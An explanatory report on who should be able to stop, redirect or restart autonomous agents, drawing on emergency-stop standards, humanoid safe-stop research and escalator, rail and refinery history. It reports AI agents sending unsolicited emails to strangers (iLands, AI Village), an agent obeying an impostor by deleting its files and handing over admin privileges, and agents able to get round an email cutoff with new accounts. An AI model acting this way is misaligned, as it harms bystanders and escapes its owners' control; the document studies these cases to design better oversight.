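# Which humans should be able to stop or redirect an autonomous agent

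## Stopping, redirecting and restarting: the choices to be made

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision. Examples include delivery robots, driverless cars and software agents that read and send email. Agents do much of their work among people who neither own them nor asked for them, and eventually one of those people will want an agent to stop. Interruption authority is the recognised power to stop an agent, and any conditions attached to that power.

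People disagree about whether the power to stop an agent belongs only to the people it works for or also to anyone it affects, because older technology offers two conflicting models. Anyone may press the red button that stops an escalator, but a computer account responds only to whoever holds the password. Either model could apply to a delivery robot, which is a moving machine on a public pavement and also, in effect, a computer account.

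### Two agents and the people around them

On 31 August 2026, a woman running in Chicago filmed several delivery robots bunched together on the pavement. Coco, the company that runs them, blamed a deployment error that had made several robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). The runner could see the obstruction, but only the company could explain its cause.

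In Philadelphia six weeks later, by contrast, a passer-by wanted to stop a robot that was making an ordinary trip. On 14 October Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communications, stood in front of a robot from the company Avride and stayed there when police ordered her to move. They arrested her on one count of disorderly conduct. *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that her objection was that the robots take the jobs of human delivery workers, and was unrelated to how this one was driving. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) notes that she had done this before and intends to do it again.

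By mid-September 2026, agents on iLands, a platform where people set up AI agents and leave them to earn money online, had been emailing journalists, lawyers and academics to offer paid services that nobody had requested. Jeff Sebo, who teaches at New York University, counted about 40 of these emails in a week. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the platform's founder, who apologised to Sebo and wrote that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the messages. Each agent had an owner, but it seems unlikely that many of the owners had chosen to contact Sebo.

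An earlier case shows how little a recipient may know about the sender. On Christmas Day 2025, the non-profit Sage gave the agents in its AI Village experiment the goal of doing random acts of kindness. One of them found the address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, in public code records and sent him a thank-you letter. Pike was furious. Willison (2025) reconstructed the episode from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. The letter carried the name of the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5, so some outraged readers blamed Anthropic, which develops Claude but had no part in running the experiment.

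Several people might want either kind of agent stopped, and each of them knows something different.

| Who might want a stop | Robot blocking a pavement | Agent sending unwanted email |
|---|---|---|
| Owner or operator | Knows the robot's instructions and can trace a fault; may not know who is stuck behind it | Knows the goal it set; may not know who has received what |
| User | The customer knows what is due and when, and nothing about the street | Often the owner; otherwise knows only the request |
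| Developer | Knows how the software behaves in general, not what is happening on this corner | Knows the model in general; may never have heard of the project |
| Passer-by or recipient | Sees the obstruction; does not know the cause or the errand | Knows the message is unwanted; may blame the wrong company |
| Police | Know the law and the dispute in front of them; know little about the machine | Know nothing until somebody complains |

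No one in the table knows everything needed to make a good decision. The owner knows the most about the causes of the agent's behavior, and the passer-by the most about its effects.

### Principals, bystanders and three separate powers

A principal is a person or organisation the agent works for and takes instructions from, such as its owner, user or developer. A bystander is a person the agent affects or meets who has no recognised authority over it. Marvin, Sebo and Pike were bystanders. A police officer can be neither, because any authority the officer has over an agent comes from the law and not from the agent's errand.

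Much design work on agents deals only with principals. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines an agent's user as the person or other AI that makes the initial request, and grades agents by the role left to that user, from "operator" to "observer". The runner in Chicago made no request, so she has no role in this scheme. The essay does show that the powers to control an agent can be separated. A "collaborator" can take over the agent's work at any time, while a "consultant" may be unable to take over but can still pause the agent, ask for changes and let it continue.

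Stopping, redirecting and restarting an agent are three different powers. A stop is a command or act that only halts what the agent is doing. A redirect gives the agent a different task. A restart lets a stopped agent continue.

A stop usually limits what an agent does, while a redirect lets whoever gives the order use the agent's abilities. Someone who can only stop a delivery robot can make a customer's lunch late. If they can also redirect it, they could have the lunch brought to their own door or send the robot into traffic. The difference is greater for the email agent, because a stranger who redirects it can use the owner's name, contacts and mailbox, whereas a stop only leaves some messages unsent.

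In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the law professor Oren Perez describes a real case that combined a stop with redirects. A stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner and gave the agent orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges. The shutdown alone would have been a nuisance, but the two redirects, the deletion and the transfer, did the lasting damage. The trick would have achieved very little if the agent had refused every order except a stop until it had verified the stranger's identity.

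A person who chooses when and where an agent stops can use the stop to do harm. A robot halted in an empty alley is easier to rob, and an email agent halted halfway through a negotiation may lose its owner the deal. Someone can also crudely steer an agent by stopping it on every route but one.

Engineers have also blurred the line between stopping an agent and redirecting it. *The “big red button” is too late*, by Arnold and Scheutz, criticises proposals that would let a human operator "interrupt or divert" a system. One of these, by the researcher Mark Riedl, would move the agent, without its knowledge, into a simulation where nothing it did would affect the real world. In engineering terms this is a diversion, but for everyone outside the simulation it works as a stop, since the agent's abilities no longer serve anyone.

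Restarting needs its own rule because the person who can see a reason to halt often cannot see when that reason has gone. The runner, for example, could not check whether Coco had fixed the routing fault, though Coco could. The reverse is true of unwanted email, because only Sebo can say whether he wants more letters. An unsubscribe link that the sender could quietly undo would be worthless to him. In Philadelphia a third party, the police, made the decision. They were in effect trying to restart the robot when they ordered Marvin out of the way.

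Restarts can also depend on evidence. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages after training a filter against the weakness the government had cited. Perez observes that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit restarts.

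### Missed stops and wrongful stops

Any rule about who may stop an agent can fail in two ways. It can lead to a missed stop, where nobody stops an agent that should have been stopped, or a wrongful stop, where someone stops the agent without good reason, by mistake or in bad faith. Giving more people the ability to stop the agent reduces missed stops but increases wrongful ones.

Suppose n people near an agent can each stop it. When something is really wrong, each of them notices and acts with probability p. When nothing is wrong, each stops it anyway with probability q. If they act independently, the chance of a missed stop on a trip that needs one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks with every person added. The chance of a wrongful stop on an ordinary trip is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which grows. Take p = 0.3 and q = 0.001, figures invented for illustration:

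| People able to stop the agent | Chance of a missed stop when one is needed | Chance of a wrongful stop on an ordinary trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.5% |

How many people should be able to stop the agent then depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how often trips go wrong. Suppose one trip in a thousand goes wrong. If a missed stop does a hundred times as much harm as a wrongful one, the total expected harm is lowest when ten people hold the power. If it does only three times as much, the total is lowest when none of them does and the agent is left to its owner. It therefore makes sense to let many more people stop an agent that can crush somebody than one that can only annoy them, provided that halting it abruptly is not also dangerous.

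Real bystanders don't act independently, which weakens the case for relying on there being many of them. They take cues from one another. Perez cites an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, where riders passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. Wrongful stops also cluster, because one determined person can raise q for a whole neighbourhood. Marvin told reporters that she stood in front of the robots whenever she saw them.

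Her case also shows that people can disagree about which stops are wrongful. To the operator, she wrongfully stopped a working robot. Marvin would say that the loss of delivery jobs is an excellent reason to stop it. Nobody can count wrongful stops until people agree on whether danger is the only good reason, or whether nuisance and political objection can also be good reasons.

### Four questions about any stop

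Perez argues that talk of a "kill switch" hides this kind of choice by treating stopping as a matter of building a reliable device. He proposes four questions to ask of any arrangement for stopping a machine: what can be halted, who may halt it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. Every answer is more complicated for an AI agent than for an escalator, where the button halts the steps, anyone present may press it, the danger is in plain view, and ordinary knowledge is enough.

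One choice is what a stop should halt. After complaints about the Christmas emails, the AI Village team changed the agents' instructions to forbid unsolicited messages. Willison at first thought this weak compared with cutting off the agents' email accounts, but then realised that they had free use of a computer and could open new webmail accounts elsewhere. Halting an agent at one point may leave the activity running at another. The unsubscribe link that iLands added stops the agent from writing to one recipient, but not to anyone else. That may be enough for a bystander, and it has little effect on the owner, so it is one of the easier stops to make widely available.

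Perez gives the example of an agent that controls a connected oven and lets it overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. The child is best placed to stop the agent but doesn't have permission. In larger systems, authority is divided, since the developer, the company deploying the agent and the firm supplying the computers can each stop only part of the system.

Arnold and Scheutz press the question about evidence hardest. They complain that proposals for a big red button don't specify what risk or level of harm would justify pushing it. The iLands emails show why this is hard. One polite email from one agent is no reason to stop anything. Forty in a week, from agents with different owners, are a burden, but each owner could truthfully say that their own agent had done almost nothing. Only the recipient, who sees the total, or the platform can see that kind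 of evidence.

A rule can give weight to what someone sees without letting them stop the agent themselves. California did this for oil refineries after a fire at Chevron's Richmond plant in 2012. Any employee there may recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. A delivery company could treat passers-by the same way, by giving them a number to call that the company must answer. But a recommendation takes time to act on, so it is useless when a robot is about to roll over somebody's foot.

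### Halted but not safe

Halting an agent does not guarantee a safe state, meaning one in which the halted agent does no further harm. Shutting off a chemical plant abruptly can release the gas that the shutdown was meant to contain, so trained operators bring it down in a set order. Software has a milder version of the problem. Perez points out that a halted agent leaves behind tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent, and somebody has to close each of these. Halting an email agent also does not recall the emails it has sent. Pike had read his letter before anyone changed the agents' instructions, which is the kind of delay Arnold and Scheutz had in mind.

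If the runner in Chicago had been able to stop the robots with a remote control, they would still have blocked the pavement. She needed to move them, which means redirecting them, and that is the most dangerous power to give to strangers. The developer can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what a robot does when someone stops it, such as pulling over to the edge of the pavement and waiting there. The passer-by then controls whether the robot stops, but not where it goes.

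## Emergency-stop standards: a button that does not ask who you are

Factory engineers long ago developed the emergency stop, which lets a person stop a machine without giving them any other control over it. It is usually a red mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the rules for it in ISO 13850. The current edition, *Safety of machinery — Emergency stop function* (2015), covers all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

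### From the press to the restart

An emergency stop begins with a single human action, such as hitting a button or pulling a rope that runs along a conveyor. ISO does not restrict who can perform it. A stop that required a password first would take more than one action, so it would not qualify.

The emergency stop overrides every other function of the machine in every operating mode, but it must not interfere with protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person.

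The machine stays stopped after the person lets go of the button. No start command affects the stopped parts until someone deliberately resets the button by hand. Resetting it only makes a start possible, and someone must then give a separate command to start the machine.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), the first edition of the standard and now withdrawn, gives more detail on the release. The stop must be released at the device itself, so a manager cannot clear it from an office. If two workers have each pressed a button, the machine cannot restart until both buttons have been released. Pull ropes can be long, so whoever resets one should be able to see all of it from the reset point. Where that is impractical, they should inspect the machinery along the whole rope before resetting it, to find out why somebody pulled it.

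As a result, anyone can stop the machine, but restarting it is much more restricted. A stranger in a factory could press the button and could probably twist it free again, since the ISO standard does not limit who may release it. To get the machine moving, they would still need the start control, which is normally at the operator's station. The button also has to be released where it was pressed, so whoever releases it can check there whether the danger has gone.

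The power to stop can be so open because one clause requires the designer to build the stop so that nobody has to consider its effects before pressing it. The designer must consider them beforehand, by choosing how quickly the machine slows, in what order its parts shut down and what has to keep running. A magnetic clamp, for example, may need to stay powered so that it doesn't drop its load. The aim is for a wrongful stop to cause nothing worse than some lost production. Not every machine achieves this, and Perez points out that an unwarranted press can injure people riding an escalator.

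The designer also decides how much a press of the button stops, which ISO calls its span of control. The default is the whole machine, but the span can be one section or a group of machines, for instance when stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. To set the span, the designer has to consider how much of the machinery is visible from the button and whether a person there could recognise a hazard by sight, sound or smell. By this logic, a button on one of the delivery robots in Chicago should stop that robot, or perhaps the cluster blocking the pavement, and leave Coco's robots in other streets running.

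### Cutting the power or keeping it on

IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Suppose a wheeled delivery robot is going down a sloping pavement.

- In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power at once. The robot coasts until friction or a mechanical brake halts it.
- In a category 1 stop, the motors first slow the robot to a standstill and then lose power. Something mechanical has to keep it from rolling away.
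- In a category 2 stop, the motors slow the robot, hold it on the slope and stay powered.

An emergency stop must end with the power off, so ISO allows only categories 0 and 1 for it and leaves the choice between them to a risk assessment. This is useful for autonomous agents because software cannot drive motors that have no power. A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered and under software control, which is fine while a robot waits for a pedestrian but less safe if the software has failed.

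### Stops that nobody presses

Many machines also make a protective stop, which happens automatically when a sensor detects a person too close to them. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a work cell at Siemens that has both a protective stop and an emergency stop. In the cell, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot carries small cubes between two stations. A conveyor encloses most of the cell, and a light curtain, which is a row of light beams, guards the open side. The robot stops when anyone breaks a beam or presses the emergency button.

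The Siemens team treats the light curtain as the main safeguard and the button as an extra. This follows ISO 13850, under which an emergency stop may not replace other safety measures. A person has to notice the danger, decide to act and reach the button, and by then it may be too late.

A light curtain has its own timing problem, because it must stand far enough away for the robot to halt before a person gets to it. Another standard, ISO 13855, gives the minimum distance:

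S = K × T + C

K is the person's speed, which the standard fixes at 1.6 metres per second for someone walking. T is the total time the robot takes to stop, and C is an allowance for how far part of a body can get through the beams before they detect it. Ding and colleagues put T at about 1.1 seconds in the worst case. The curtain reacts in 11 milliseconds, and the robot needs most of the remaining time to come to a balanced standstill. K × T alone is therefore about 1.8 metres, more than the shorter side of the cell. The distance has to be greater still if the robot might be walking towards the person.

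A protective stop, unlike a button, works even for a bystander who is a small child or is looking at their phone. It also lets anyone stop a robot by standing in its way. Carolyn Marvin presumably relied on something like this when she stepped in front of the Avride robot in Philadelphia.

However, Marvin could stop the robot only while she stood in its way, whereas a latched button would have kept it stopped after the police took her away. In the Siemens cell, the robot stays stopped after any interruption until an operator acknowledges the interruption on a control panel. If a delivery robot worked this way, the first pedestrian to cross its path would strand it, so a robot on a pavement needs to set off again by itself once the way is clear.

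The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, required every robot to have at least one protective stop function to which external safety devices can connect, according to the OPC Foundation, which publishes data standards for factory equipment. ISO revised the standard in 2025. According to Ding and colleagues, it and a companion document now define several ways for robots to share a space with people, such as adjusting their speed as someone approaches or limiting the force of any contact.

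### Standards for places without strangers

The 1996 edition of ISO 13850 required stop devices to be easy to use for the operator and "others who may need to operate" them. In a factory, those others are colleagues, cleaners and visitors. The employer let them in and can remove anyone who repeatedly misuses the button. An emergency stop can work without an identity check partly because someone has already checked identities at the entrance. A delivery robot on a pavement also needs an emergency stop, but nobody controls who can reach it.

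Most standards for mobile robots still assume a workplace with limited public access. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks. ISO has also been drafting a standard for other industrial mobile robots, which defines an industrial environment as a workplace where the public is "excluded or restricted from access". *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, an ISO draft for machines that must balance, uses the same definition.

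Robots outside industry come under ISO 13482. The current edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), mainly covers mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people. A draft of its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers service robots in personal and professional use. The draft relies on ISO 13850 for emergency stops and has separate clauses on stopping, on interlocks that prevent an unwanted restart, and on protection against unauthorised use. Because it treats stopping separately from unauthorised use, the draft would suit a robot that strangers may stop but only its operator may command.

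The new edition may only partly cover delivery robots that travel on pavements and cross roads, or not cover them at all. The draft excludes anything faster than 20 kilometres per hour, sets no requirements for taking part in road traffic, and leaves "autonomous driving Cargo e-Transporters" to a different standard, IEC 63281-2-2.

*Robots for household and similar use* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, is a draft of IEC 63682, a separate standard for household robots.

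| Standard | Machines | Setting | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13850 | Almost all machines with an emergency stop | Any | 2015 edition in force; under periodic review since October 2025 |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Industrial | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Industrial | 2023 edition |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots; service robots in the next edition | Non-industrial | 2014 edition in force; final draft registered in July 2025 and still unpublished in June 2026 |
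| ISO 25785-1 | Robots that have to balance | Industrial, public excluded or restricted | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| BSI's draft of IEC 63682 | Household robots | Homes | Draft, January 2026 |

The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive, takes a different approach by providing for a remote supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery. The supervisor, whom the operator chooses, may stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, but may not use the supervisory function to give it other work. This limited power to redirect would have suited the Chicago robots, which needed somebody to move them out of the way, but it does not help a passer-by who cannot reach the supervisor.

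### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A walking robot falls over when an emergency stop cuts its power, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. Emergency stops traditionally rest on the assumption that a machine without power is harmless, and Ding and colleagues call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap". A humanoid's safe state is standing still, which requires its software, sensors and motors to all keep working.

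For this reason, the stop in the Siemens cell sends a wireless message that makes the control program halt the robot upright, rather than cutting the robot's power. Halting too abruptly can itself topple the robot, and if one foot is in the air, the robot has to put it down first. The stopping time therefore depends on when in the stride somebody presses the button.

Safety engineers cannot yet certify a stop like this. In a conventional Siemens design, two monitored switches cut the power, and the calculated chance of a dangerous failure is 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about once in 700 million hours. Nobody has an equivalent figure for the G1's balancing software. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their stop to category 1, but note that the category depends on whether and when the robot eventually loses power. The comparison seems generous, because a category 1 stop ends with the power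 off and this robot needs power to remain standing. Its stop seems closer to category 2, which ISO did not accept for emergencies in 1996.

Emergency stops are also meant to spare the person at the button from thinking about the effects, but that does not work for a balancing robot. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask, "If we press the button, would the robot survive the stop?" They propose keeping the robot out of situations where it would not. They gave a G1 robot an emergency routine that ends with both feet planted and both arms raised. They then simulated the routine from many moments in the robot's task, recorded which attempts succeeded, and trained a neural network to predict success. Failures were rare, so they concentrated later simulations on borderline cases, where more data would improve the network most.

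The network runs while the robot works. When the predicted chance of a safe stop drops below a set threshold, the network triggers the emergency routine itself, while the robot can still stop safely. If the predictions are right, a person can then press the stop button at almost any moment without having to judge the robot's balance. However, the team trained the network for a known task in a known environment, conditions that a street does not provide.

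*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) instead has the robot decide how to stop after the button is pressed. One network estimates whether an upright stop will succeed, and another estimates how close the robot is to an unavoidable fall. The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimates have been favourable over the last few moments. Otherwise it stops trying to stand, and its joints resist movement to soften the fall.

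In simulation, the upright stop worked in 96.4% of 179,650 trials, which began from poses and speeds in recordings of human movement. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second and dropped somewhere between 2 and 3. The check that decides whether to attempt the stop is deliberately cautious. It approves only 3.89% of the stops that would fail, and 99.78% of those it approves succeed. If these figures describe the same trials, the check approves only about two thirds of the stops that would have worked, and in the remaining third the robot would go down when it could have stayed on its feet.

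Making a humanoid fall may be reasonable if it would otherwise walk into somebody, but it is hard to justify for a prank. A wrongful stop on an ordinary machine mostly wastes time, while a heavy, fast-moving humanoid can fall among the people nearby, so there is a stronger case for limiting who can press the button. Operators could reduce the danger by making humanoids walk slowly near people. This would be better than taking the button away, because bystanders would still have a stop and it would work more often.

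This problem arises in the drafting of ISO 25785-1, which covers any industrial robot, on legs or wheels, that "could become unstable in the absence of power". DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of the European adoption project to 9 January 2026. The finished standard will not apply to a humanoid in a shopping centre, because the public can walk in. For robots outside industry, the draft refers to ISO 13482. The EU AI Act has a similar gap, since it requires high-risk systems to come to a halt in a safe state but gives little guidance on what a safe state is.

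### When the only stop is in an app

A robot whose only stop is a command in its operator's phone app is hard to reconcile with ISO 13850. The standard calls for a single action, but the operator has to unlock the phone, open the app and pick out the right robot. The stop must also be available at all times, and the app is unavailable whenever the phone or the network is down. A bystander without an account cannot use it. The app suits a distant operator, but people standing next to the robot need another way to stop it.

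Engineers have a good way to handle a lost connection, which is to stop the machine. Under the 1996 edition of ISO 13850, a pull rope that snaps has to stop the machine, just as if somebody had pulled it. The Siemens cell applies the same principle to radio. Ding and colleagues cut the link to the robot in four ways, three times each, including by switching off the wireless access point and disconnecting its antenna. Every time, the robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds. A delivery robot could likewise halt when it loses contact with its operator, preferably after getting out of people's way. But a passer-by would still have no way to stop it while the connection is working.

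Satyress, a Californian company, has told the public how to disable the four-legged rescue robot it is developing. The robot, called ThreeHalves, stands more than six feet tall and can carry a chainsaw. According to *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026), the company's website describes brakes and locking pins that immobilise the robot if a system fails, and explains that piercing its shared air reservoirs will stop it moving. A bystander needs no account or permission to pierce a reservoir, but must have read the website, be carrying something sharp and be willing to approach the robot. The reservoir would presumably need repair before the robot could work again.

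## What happened when the public was given a stop

Escalators, trains and refineries have had emergency stops for decades, so there is a record of how people use them. Anyone may stop an escalator. A train passenger may sound an alarm, but between stations the driver decides how to respond. In a refinery, trained operators decide whether to stop. All three have had cases where nobody made a needed stop, and the two open to the public, escalators and trains, have also had many wrongful stops.

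### The escalator at Davis station

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell near the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Surveillance video that Braddish describes in *Escalator accident* shows the machinery catching his coat. He tried to unzip it and pull free, but the fabric tightened around his neck until he collapsed. More than a dozen commuters walked past. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026), a passer-by called 911 about 18 minutes after the fall. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

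These commuters had a marked stop button beside them and didn't need permission to press it. Perez notes that two of them pulled briefly at McCluskey before moving on, and somebody eventually phoned for help. Those three people saw that something was wrong and were willing to act, but perhaps they didn't notice the button or didn't think it was meant for them to use. The caller asked for someone to come and deal with the escalator, apparently without realising that any member of the public could stop it.

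Having many people present did not help McCluskey, perhaps because each took a cue from those who had already walked by. But Perez cites research by Richard Philpot and colleagues, who studied CCTV footage of public conflicts in several countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in nine cases out of ten. Pressing a button takes very little courage compared with separating two people who are fighting, but a person has to know that the button is there and what it does.

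The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, responded to the death with a campaign reminding riders they could press the button. In July the same escalator caught a second rider's clothing. Somebody stopped it within about two minutes, and she escaped with a hand injury. WHDH (2026) reported that the person who pressed the button had been just ahead of her. A month earlier, passers-by had stopped an escalator in neighbouring Cambridge after it caught someone's loose clothing. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) records that firefighters and transit staff freed that person unhurt.

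The campaign probably helped, but one failure followed by two successes is weak evidence. By then, news reports about the video had told much of the Boston area about the button, so coverage of McCluskey's death may explain some of the improvement. The circumstances also differed, since in July a fellow rider was right in front of the woman who fell, while the people who passed McCluskey were on the staircase alongside. Boston riders had also pressed the button long before any campaign. In 2011, according to NBC10 Boston, two hockey fans pulled people off a man at the bottom of a pile-up on a crowded escalator, and someone else hit the emergency stop. Nobody knows how often riders press the button when they should, because a death gets far more coverage than a prompt stop.

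### Hiding the button

Washington's transit authority initially chose not to publicise its escalator stop buttons because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. In 1989, after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider, the authority ordered prominent signs for the buttons. Hiding a stop button reduces pranks, but anyone who gets caught then depends on a passer-by who knows where to find it.

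The officials were right that pranks happen. At Metro, the Los Angeles transit agency, an employee responsible for escalators watched on security cameras as children shut down every escalator in a station (Metro, 2008). Staff then had to spend time and money restarting them. The escalators also stopped automatically if someone kicked a side plate or caught a shoe in the comb at either end. They still ran 99% of the time by the agency's count. Passengers believed they were always broken, so the reputation of an open stop may suffer more than the service does.

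Signs may not achieve much on their own. In March 2026 Washington's Metro placed a bollard and "no luggage" signs in front of a bank of escalators at Dulles airport. A reporter watched for about 15 minutes, and almost everyone got on with their bags, according to WTOP's *A new Metro safety measure at Dulles Airport seems invisible to most* (2026). Those travellers had a reason to ignore the signs, since the alternative was finding a lift, and nobody has a similar reason to ignore a stop button when a person is choking. Still, some of the travellers seem not to have noticed the signs, and a person who has never noticed a stop button is unlikely to look for it in a panic. The City of Cambridge therefore asks riders to find the buttons as they approach an escalator.

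That advice works because escalator buttons are in predictable places, at the top and the bottom, and the public has had decades to learn this. Pavement robots have no such convention. If every company puts its button somewhere different, or hides it to discourage teenagers, many people entitled to stop a robot will not manage to stop it in time.

### From the guard's detonators to the passenger's handle

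Stopping a train is more complicated than stopping an escalator because other trains use the same track. Signals keep trains apart by letting only one at a time into each stretch of track. If a train halts unexpectedly, the one behind it may be too close to brake in time.

Railway companies dealt with this by giving many of their staff the power to stop trains. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, when a train stopped on the line, the guard at the rear had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first. He then clipped small explosive charges called detonators to the rail, where the next train's wheels would set them off. Drivers, guards, gatekeepers and the men who signalled in fog all had to carry detonators on duty. A driver who heard one explode had to stop, and could then proceed only with caution. If no further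 signal followed, he had to assume there was danger.

Faster trains needed more room to brake, so guards would have had to walk further. Railways turned to quicker methods. Crews can now warn the signaller by radio or lineside telephone. They can also clip a short wire across the two rails, which makes the signalling system register that stretch of line as occupied. The signals behind the train then change to danger automatically.

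Passengers have never had as much control as the staff. In 1868 Parliament required railways to give passengers a way to communicate with the crew, but not a way to stop the train. By 1933 the handle in a London carriage carried the words "ALARM SIGNAL, to stop train pull handle". Designers have since moved back towards communication. On current carriages, the alarm applies the brakes if a passenger uses it while the train is standing at a platform. If a passenger uses it between stations, the train keeps moving, and the driver chooses whether to stop there or carry on to the next platform.

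This is sensible because passengers in a smoky carriage need to get out, and they can do that much more safely at a platform than in a tunnel. The passenger can see the smoke, but the driver knows how far away the next platform is, and the controllers know where the other trains are. The passenger can use the alarm to alert the driver, but not to choose where the train stops.

### An alarm with no reply

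The weakness of this design is that a passenger who uses the alarm correctly may see nothing happen. In August 2013, an electrical fault in a train's motor filled a carriage with smoke at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm. They could not open the doors and saw no response, so about thirteen of them, including some children, climbed out from the ends of the carriages onto the track. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch concluded that people grew more frightened because nobody seemed to be reacting and no employee was in sight.

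Ten years later, in May 2023, it happened again on a larger scale. A train stopped at Clapham Common station with two of its six cars still in the tunnel, and about 100 of the estimated 500 people on board got themselves out. The investigators thought that a failure to apply the lessons of Holland Park might have been an underlying factor.

Perez concludes that in both cases the alarm worked as designed and the passengers used it properly, but nobody told them it had been received, and the doors stayed shut. This is a serious objection to any stop that works by asking a trained person to decide, because passengers cannot tell an alarm that the driver is considering from a broken one. People who believe that the official stop has failed will try something else, and what passengers tried at Holland Park may have been more dangerous than waiting.

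An immediate reply would remove much of this problem. The driver could speak to the carriage, or a recorded message could at least confirm that the alarm was received and explain that the train is continuing to the next platform. A company whose robot or software agent takes complaints from strangers also needs to reply immediately. If a pedestrian presses a button and the robot continues for ten metres to reach wider pavement, it should announce what it is doing, or the pedestrian may well conclude that the button is fake and kick the robot.

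### When the halt causes the accident

An escalator that loses power can still be used as stairs, but a chemical reactor that loses power can remain dangerous because the material inside may be very hot, under high pressure or halfway through a reaction. The running process keeps that material under control. If somebody cuts the power to the cooling, for instance, heat from the reaction builds up. A hotter reaction usually runs faster and gives off more heat, until the vessel bursts or vents toxic gas. Closing the wrong valve can have a similar effect by trapping pressure that was escaping safely.

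Engineers therefore plan the shutdown with several layers of protection. When an alarm sounds, the operators respond first. If a measurement such as pressure crosses a set limit, an automatic system of sensors and valves brings the plant to a safe state. The next layers are relief valves, which let out excess pressure, and physical barriers to contain a leak. Engineers commonly build the automatic system so that a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state.

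American federal law assigns emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators". Likewise, when a federal court halts work at a site that poses an imminent danger, its order may not bar the people needed to stop the work "in a safe and orderly manner".

A railway accident in Quebec shows what can go wrong when people shut down a machine whose workings they cannot see. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it depended partly on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. With the engine off, the air pressure slowly leaked away, and shortly before one in the morning the train began to roll.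 It derailed in the centre of the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The firefighters acted reasonably. They could see that the engine was burning, but not that it was helping to hold the train. A stranger who stops a program managing a building's heating could do similar harm unless something else takes over.

### Workers who see the danger first

Letting only qualified operators stop a process excludes other workers who might notice a leak. American law first let these workers withdraw from danger. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court recognised a right to refuse work that an employee reasonably believes would cause death or serious injury.

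The right to refuse is much narrower than a power to stop. The employee withdraws only their own labour, and the plant may carry on without them. If a pipe is about to rupture, refusing to stand next to it protects that employee but not the others. But a refusal can't trigger an accident the way an abrupt shutdown can, and nobody has to check the employee's technical judgment before letting them walk away, so almost anyone can safely be given this right. A bystander has a rough equivalent in declining to deal with a software agent or blocking its messages, though the agent keeps running.

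California's refinery rule, which took effect in October 2017, goes further. It requires employers to guarantee that any employee can recommend a shutdown and that the operator in charge can order one. The operator's power may be the more important of the two, because a recommendation is of little use if the operator who receives it has to persuade a manager worried about lost production.

Like the train alarm, the rule leaves the shutdown to trained staff, but here the warning also comes from a trained colleague. Refinery workers know the plant, the operator probably knows them, and a false warning could damage their standing at work, none of which is true of a passenger. An operator who receives warnings from anonymous strangers will have more trouble telling which are serious, and may start to discount them all.

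### Trained people miss stops too

The case for leaving the decision to experts depends on the experts making that decision, and they often don't. At 2:51 one morning in November 2014, control room alarms at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, signalled high pressure. The staff blamed a long-standing problem with condensate, which they believed was mostly water. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. Experience made this mistake easier, because a newcomer would not have known about the condensate problem.

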